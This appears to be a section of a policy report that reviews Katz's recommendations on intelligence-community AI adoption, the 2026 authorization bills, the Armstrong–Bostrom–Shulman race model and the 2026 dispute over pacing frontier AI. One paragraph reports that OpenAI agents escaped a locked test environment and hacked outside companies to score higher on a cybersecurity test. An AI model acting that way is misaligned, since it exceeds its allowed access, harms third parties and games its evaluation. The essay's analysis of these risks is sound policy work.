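| Give science and technology a higher place in the IC's list of priorities | Public threat assessments now give AI more prominence, but the list is secret | Probably |
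| Compare American and rival technology strategies every year | The comparison would probably be secret | Unknown |
| Review the skills of staff who counter Chinese espionage, including their Chinese and their grasp of new technology | The results would probably be secret | Unknown |

The public record does not show that the IC rejected any of the four. The CIA has increased its focus on China. It created a China Mission Center in 2021, and William Burns, then its director, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the share of the agency's budget devoted to China had more than doubled in two years. But that money covers all of the agency's work on China, so the increase doesn't show whether the number of posts for technology collection doubled.

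The evidence that the IC has adopted AI for its own work is better. Besides the CIA's 300 projects, SCSP reports that the agency expects its officers to manage mixed teams of people and machines within a decade, with AI acting as an "autonomous partner." The Defense Intelligence Agency said it had recently completed one purchasing process in 40 days, compared with the 2.5 years that a software firm had described to Katz. The DIA has also helped deliver tools such as ChatDIA to military commands in as little as three months. The CIA's mixed teams are still a plan, and officials chose all these examples for a friendly audience, so the examples show the agencies at their best.

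Rules for the whole community have come more slowly. In March 2026, ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*. This was part of a wider modernisation effort, largely about cybersecurity, that also included a shared store of security authorisations. The store resembles Katz's proposal that agencies approve software once for the whole IC. That June, DiMolfetta reports, President Trump picked Jay Clayton to lead ODNI, so the framework may become an example of Katz's complaint that leaders leave before their technology projects mature.

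Congress has also drafted rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May, has a separate title on AI. Much of it concerns the dangers of haste:

- ODNI would review the use of AI in intelligence that informs lethal targeting, and analysts would study how frontier models could introduce errors.
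- The IC would have to check that its tests keep pace with the abilities of its AI systems, and track incidents in which someone compromises them.
- Departments outside the IC could not use its information in AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, until ODNI had reviewed the controls on such agents' access.
- The NSA would run a three-year trial of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, including intelligence about foreign attempts to sabotage training data.

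These measures are close to Katz's advice on security, and the last addresses data poisoning directly. Other parts of the bill go against his advice on organisation. Katz wanted ODNI to lead innovation across the IC, and its chief data officer to set common standards for labelling data. The Senate Intelligence Committee would close ODNI's Innovation Unit within 90 days of the bill becoming law and repeal the legal basis for the chief data officer. Agencies could keep adopting AI without either, but common standards would probably be harder to achieve.

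In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill, which also emphasized AI, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). Neither bill was law at that point, and the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

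## How his race differs from other AI races

Katz's third premise was that the upper hand goes to whoever adapts fastest. Whether that is true depends on what the contestants are racing to do. People who talk about an AI race between the United States and China can mean at least three different contests:

- In an adoption race, governments compete to put AI into their daily work, such as translating intercepts or sorting satellite images.
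- In a frontier race, companies and countries compete to build the most capable models.
- In an arms race, armed forces build AI weapons in answer to each other's.

A lead in one AI race doesn't guarantee a lead in another, and moving fast carries different risks in each. Many writers still treat these races as one. Anthropic, for instance, has argued that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

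### The race Katz meant

Katz meant the race to adopt technology. In the 2021 CSIS report, he expected private companies to create most of the important technology and wanted the IC to be a "fast follower" of them. He wrote that no technology, or set of technologies, would decisively deliver an intelligence advantage, and that no advantage would be "long sustained," because technology shifts quickly and adversaries find ways around it. An agency that leads one year therefore has to adapt again the next. He thought the speed at which the IC adapted would probably be decisive.

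He was not entirely consistent. In the chapter on long-term research, he wanted the IC to gain a "decisive" advantage over China in the coming decades from fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing. He also thought the race in quantum encryption and decryption could determine the future of signals intelligence. Codebreaking is a plausible exception to his rule, since an intelligence service that can read everyone's messages gains a great deal even if it is slow at everything else.

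The usual claim about the frontier race is very different. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build AI far more capable than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage," enough to dominate the world. The advantage would come from AI speeding up AI research. Suppose one company is six months ahead when its models begin to make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has done research that would have taken five years at the old pace. If that happened, how quickly the IC adopted other people's models would matter much less than which country's companies reached that point first.

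This claim has more support than it had when Katz wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But the best Chinese models are still only months behind, so nobody has yet turned a faster pace into a lasting lead.

Katz also had different dangers in mind. His chapters on threats, security and ethics cover error, bias, data poisoning and misuse by adversaries, but do not discuss people losing control of an advanced AI system. That was reasonable for a study of near-term tools for sorting images and summarising reports. It is less adequate now that intelligence agencies could also adopt AI agents, which can take actions nobody asked for.

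### Jeffrey Ding on spreading a technology

The best case for Katz's emphasis comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computing, affect the balance of power mainly through how widely countries use them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools and methods through many industries and pulled ahead economically. Europe had many of the best scientists, but Ding attributed much of the American lead to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers the country trained, who could put the machines to work.

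If AI follows the same pattern, Katz was right to care more about whether thousands of analysts use decent tools than about who invents the best ones. His proposals to train analysts and procurement officers in digital skills also fit Ding's account well.

But Ding was explaining economic growth over decades, and intelligence can work differently. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park helped the Allies enormously in the Second World War with machines that hardly anyone else knew about. The machines were valuable partly because they were secret, and that secrecy kept the technology from spreading. Ding's argument therefore applies better to analysis, where many people do similar work, than to breaking a cipher or breaking into a foreign network.

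Ding's work is also evidence against Katz's premise 2. Katz had relied on Kai-Fu Lee's view that China's political culture would speed up deployment. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit," Ding found that China ranked much higher on international measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its people and businesses used new technology. He warned that observers who look mostly at research spending and inventions will overestimate China.

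Limited access to chips seems to add to the problem. Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter American export controls would widen the gap with the United States in adopting AI, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. His remark implies that China was already behind. Wang had a commercial reason to complain about the controls, but no obvious reason to exaggerate China's weakness in adoption.

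China's government is trying to fix this with its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into fields such as manufacturing, health care, education and government services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Ding's figures describe the whole economy, and a country whose small factories are slow to buy software may still equip its security services quickly. China's dense camera networks suggest that it can spread a technology well when the state is the customer. Ding therefore gives reason to doubt that China has a general advantage in adoption, but he leaves open whether its intelligence services have one.

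### Objections to calling it a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, set out three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can create fear and make cooperation harder, even if nobody is racing. A real race can lead developers to neglect safety and can raise the risk of conflict. If somebody wins the race, the winner may gain too much power.

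Katz expected no lasting victory, so their worry about a victor hardly applies to him. Their worry about language does apply, because he wrote of a "race for technological intelligence superiority," and an official who believes the country is losing a race may find it easier to skip a privacy review. Agencies in an adoption race may also neglect safety, although one that rushes a poor summarising tool into use will usually harm its own analysis first.

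Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, objected to the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In an arms race, each side normally builds up its military unusually fast in response to the other, whereas armed forces were spending only a small part of their budgets on AI. AI is also a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Scharre still thought competition could be dangerous, because a country that fears falling behind may field systems before testing them properly.

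Translation software isn't a weapon, so Scharre's point about the term does not affect Katz, but his point about testing does. If an agency rushes out a warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack, other countries could suffer from the error too. Katz's insistence on rigorous security standards partly answers this concern, though it fits poorly with his premise that the advantage goes to the fastest.

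More recent critics have mostly attacked the frontier race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the story that the winner will be whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. It traces American export controls partly to that story. Both criticisms could be right without weakening Katz's case, because a government with no interest in superintelligence may still want software that recognises an American spy.

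"Race" describes only part of Katz's argument, because redesigning tradecraft is slow work and competition from private companies has nothing to do with beating China. One can fairly reply to all these critics that a rival's progress is real whatever anyone calls it. But the word still affects which response looks sensible, because going faster is always good in a race.

### Racing to the precipice

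In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of how a race can make AI development dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

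The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and team A has a capability of 1.4 while team B has 1.0. A wins in every case, but its precautions depend on what the teams know.

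If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets safety at half its capability, so A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. The weaker team takes more risk because it is less likely to win by being careful.

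If both teams' capabilities are public, A's safety level falls to 0.4, the gap between the teams. If A chose 0.5 instead, its score would be 0.9, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. B would then have almost a 10 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to losing because it sees A's success as no better than a disaster. At a safety level of 0.4, A's score is 1.0, which B could match only by dropping every precaution.

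| What the teams know | A's safety | Risk of disaster in this example | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

The averages come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. More knowledge and more hostility both make this race more dangerous. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, the average risk drops to about 19 per cent with private knowledge and 23 per cent with public knowledge.

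Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can become safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. With enmity (e) and the relative importance of skill (µ) both at 0.5, the average risk is about 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of real danger.

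Public knowledge also makes a large lead safer than a small one, because the winner's safety then equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Amodei made a similar point in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, nothing would stop either of them from pushing ahead.

### Spying on a rival's AI

Katz wanted the US intelligence community to collect and analyse much more intelligence on foreign technology, especially China's. In the model, that could make matters worse. If the American government learned that China was close behind, it might press its companies to test less. If Chinese spies were equally successful, both countries would be closer to the dangerous case of public knowledge.

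The model fits the adoption race poorly, however, because that race has no single winner and no disaster that ends it. It also leaves out the case in which only one side learns the other's capability, which is presumably what the intelligence community would be trying to achieve. Frontier companies already know a good deal about each other from published test scores, so intelligence would add most about secret projects.

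A bigger difficulty is that nobody in the model holds false beliefs, whereas governments that lack information often assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts conclude that this fear was unfounded, as the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Better knowledge of Chinese AI could also ease fears if China turned out to be further behind than Washington thought, but it could equally bring bad news.

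Intelligence can also help countries leave a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might agree to be more careful than they would be at equilibrium, but such a deal is fragile if nobody can detect cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance with their 1972 arms agreements. AI is harder to check, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which model is being trained inside. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its talks on AI with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. The technology analysts Katz wanted would be useful for that work.

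### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This was a small example of loss of control, which Katz's chapters on risk don't cover.

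A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each "company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone, but did not name China (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said separately that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

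Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further that November by proposing legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside them. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later models.

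Amodei opposed a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," but he also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Katz had thought those controls ill-suited to preserving an advantage. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's answer to worries about China is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

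In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) thought the lead was far too short for that. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expected that making superintelligence safe would require a slowdown of many years, and that the United States could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He favored pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. He estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

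How far safety measures would set a country back also depends on which measures it adopts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that typical safety laws would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. A country able to train a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger. This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would hand the race to China, but it does not cover a pause of several years, which would set a country back much further.

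David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarizing Axios's reporting). He had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Yet he also told the companies to slow down on their own, and he preferred product liability to a system of government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

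Sacks has a point that large companies can gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the July signatories wanted governments to solve that problem. Liability might reduce the pressure on American companies to keep pace with each other, but American courts would have trouble holding Chinese companies liable.

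Sacks helped write the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which describes a contest for global dominance. That year he also defended selling some American chips to China, to keep Chinese companies from all turning to Huawei. Amodei wants to restrict chips so that the United States has room to be careful, whereas Sacks was more worried about losing the market.

### Adopting quickly while building slowly

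Someone can accept Katz's argument without taking a side in this dispute. Katz was concerned with how quickly agencies use existing models, while the signatories, Amodei and Lifland were concerned with how quickly companies build more capable ones. A person can consistently want the CIA to translate documents with today's models by next month and want OpenAI to take longer to build future models.

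Amodei's waiting period would barely affect such work. It would stop a company from using a new model to improve its successors, but the CIA could still use that model to summarise reports. Even a 90-day government hold on a release would be short compared with the procurement delays that firms described to Katz. Slower progress at the frontier might even help the IC adopt AI, because agencies would have more time to buy a tool, test it and train people before it became outdated.

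The two aims conflict in places. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may want the most capable model immediately. Large government contracts also give AI companies more money to spend on the next model. And if the United States slowed down and China did not, American agencies would eventually have inferior tools, however quickly they adopted them. That risk is a reason to seek an agreement with China and to have an intelligence service that can verify compliance.
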